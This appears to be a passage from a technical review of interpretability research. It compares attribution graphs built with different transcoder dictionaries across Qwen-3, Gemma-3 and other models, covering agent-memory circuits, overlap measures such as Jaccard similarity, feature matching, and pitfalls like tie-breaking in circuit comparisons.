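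Mao and colleagues repeated their study of agent memory on Gemma-3, using the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. They measured how much more the probability of the model's top prediction fell when they removed the ten main circuit features than when they removed random features from the same layers.

| Model | Writing facts | Managing conflicts | Reading facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
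| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, the smallest model shows a clear effect only for the circuit that manages conflicts, and the effects of the writing and reading circuits become clear at 4B. At that size, the writing and reading circuits also share a group of late features, in layer 35 of Qwen-3 and layer 31 of Gemma-3. But the effect of the writing circuit is more than twice as large in Qwen-3 4B as in Gemma-3 4B. All of these dictionaries are PLTs, so the agreement doesn't rule out a weakness that PLTs share, such as a failure to represent the writing and reading circuits of small models.

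### How much do the graphs overlap?

Lindsey and colleagues published the broadest comparison of open PLTs and CLTs. Lin (2025) announced it in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* as joint work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. CLTs had higher replacement scores than PLTs on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but these scores don't measure what the graphs contain. Two graphs that both score 0.7 could trace the same share of influence through different concepts.

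There seems to be no published figure yet for how much transcoder graphs of the same prompt overlap when the dictionary, its width or its seed changes. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set. Two circuits with ten features each, five of them shared, score 5/15, or 0.33. Mao and colleagues use it to compare circuits for different tasks within one dictionary, where every feature has a fixed number. Two separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, so researchers first have to decide which features count as the same.

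**Matching by weights.** Shabalin and Piotrowski paired features with neurons in Gemma 3 4B when their decoders had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, then tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.998 in layer 20 but only 0.555 in layer 10. Matching by decoders alone would have counted many layer 10 pairs as the same unit, although they were active at different times.

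Requiring both encoders and decoders to match avoids this problem but gives low recurrence figures. In the seed experiment with 256,000 features, recurring features accounted for about 20% of activations. If graph nodes recurred at that rate, two graphs of equal size would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 / (2 − 0.2), or about 0.11. The true value could be higher, because graphs contain the most influential features, which may be more stable than average.

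Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a striking overlap between transcoder graphs and neuron graphs of the same model, with many pairs of nodes that have similar connections and promote similar tokens. They roughly estimate that, in the sparser transcoders, the neuron matching a neuron feature has about a 50% chance of also appearing in the neuron circuit. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B, about 60% of the feature nodes are neuron features. Together, these figures suggest that around 30% of late-layer nodes have a direct counterpart, but this is an estimate from separate measurements rather than a count of shared nodes.

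*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compares SAE graphs between seeds. When a graph keeps only the selected features, the part it loses lies on features just below the cut-off. A strict comparison of node lists could therefore exaggerate the difference between two graphs. For example, if both keep 64 features, a feature ranked 64th in one dictionary is kept, while its counterpart ranked 65th in the other is dropped.

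*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) shows that circuits can also appear more similar than they are. The circuits it compared seemed to share many attention heads, but many heads had exactly the same score, and the program always broke ties in the same order. When the researchers broke them at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03. In another comparison, even random circuits of matched size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap figure therefore means little without a random baseline and a stated rule for breaking ties.

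Some comparisons would avoid the matching problem. Lindsey and colleagues finetuned a PLT for GPT-2, and its features kept their numbers, so researchers could check whether the same features appear in its graphs before and after finetuning. For separately trained dictionaries, they could apply the grouping rules of Birardi and Paulo to both graphs and compare the resulting supernodes. Two sets of narrower "Texas" features would then count as a match even if no individual features corresponded.

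### Which kinds of claim agree?

| Kind of claim | Agreement | Disagreement or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts are present | Periodic number features, line positions, planned words, "Texas", forms of "sell" | Present-tense verb lists in the MIT licence |
| Which intermediate steps occur | "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" | The grammar step in the licence; backward planning in couplets |
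| In which layer | Late memory features in Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 | Character count in Haiku and Gemma; early layers dominate CLT graphs |
| Through how many steps | No clear case | Average paths of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs |
| With what share of the effect | Addition, approximately | Writing circuits in Qwen-3 and Gemma-3; replacement scores of PLTs and CLTs |

Agreement about concepts is the easiest to get, because researchers usually knew which concept they were looking for, and a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features is likely to contain something close to it. The addition study is stronger than most because it also tested the effect of removing the features.

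An intermediate step is harder to reproduce because the graph must contain the right connection as well as the right features. Feature splitting can also make one step look like several. For a word that rhymes with "bent", Lindsey and colleagues found separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the full rhyme. They can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule. If dictionaries trained with different seeds produced the same set of endings, it would become more likely that the model combines several rules.

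Even when two graphs agree on the concepts, claims about layers need some care. CLT features can write to much later layers, so comparing the layers they write to would be fairer than comparing the layers where they appear in the graph.

The measured share of an effect depends on how many features a researcher includes. In Qwen-3 8B, the effect of the writing circuit rose from 0.224 with the top ten features to 0.358 with the top 100, while in the 4B model it hardly changed. So two dictionaries that split the same mechanism into different numbers of features would give different results for their top ten, even if they captured the mechanism equally well.
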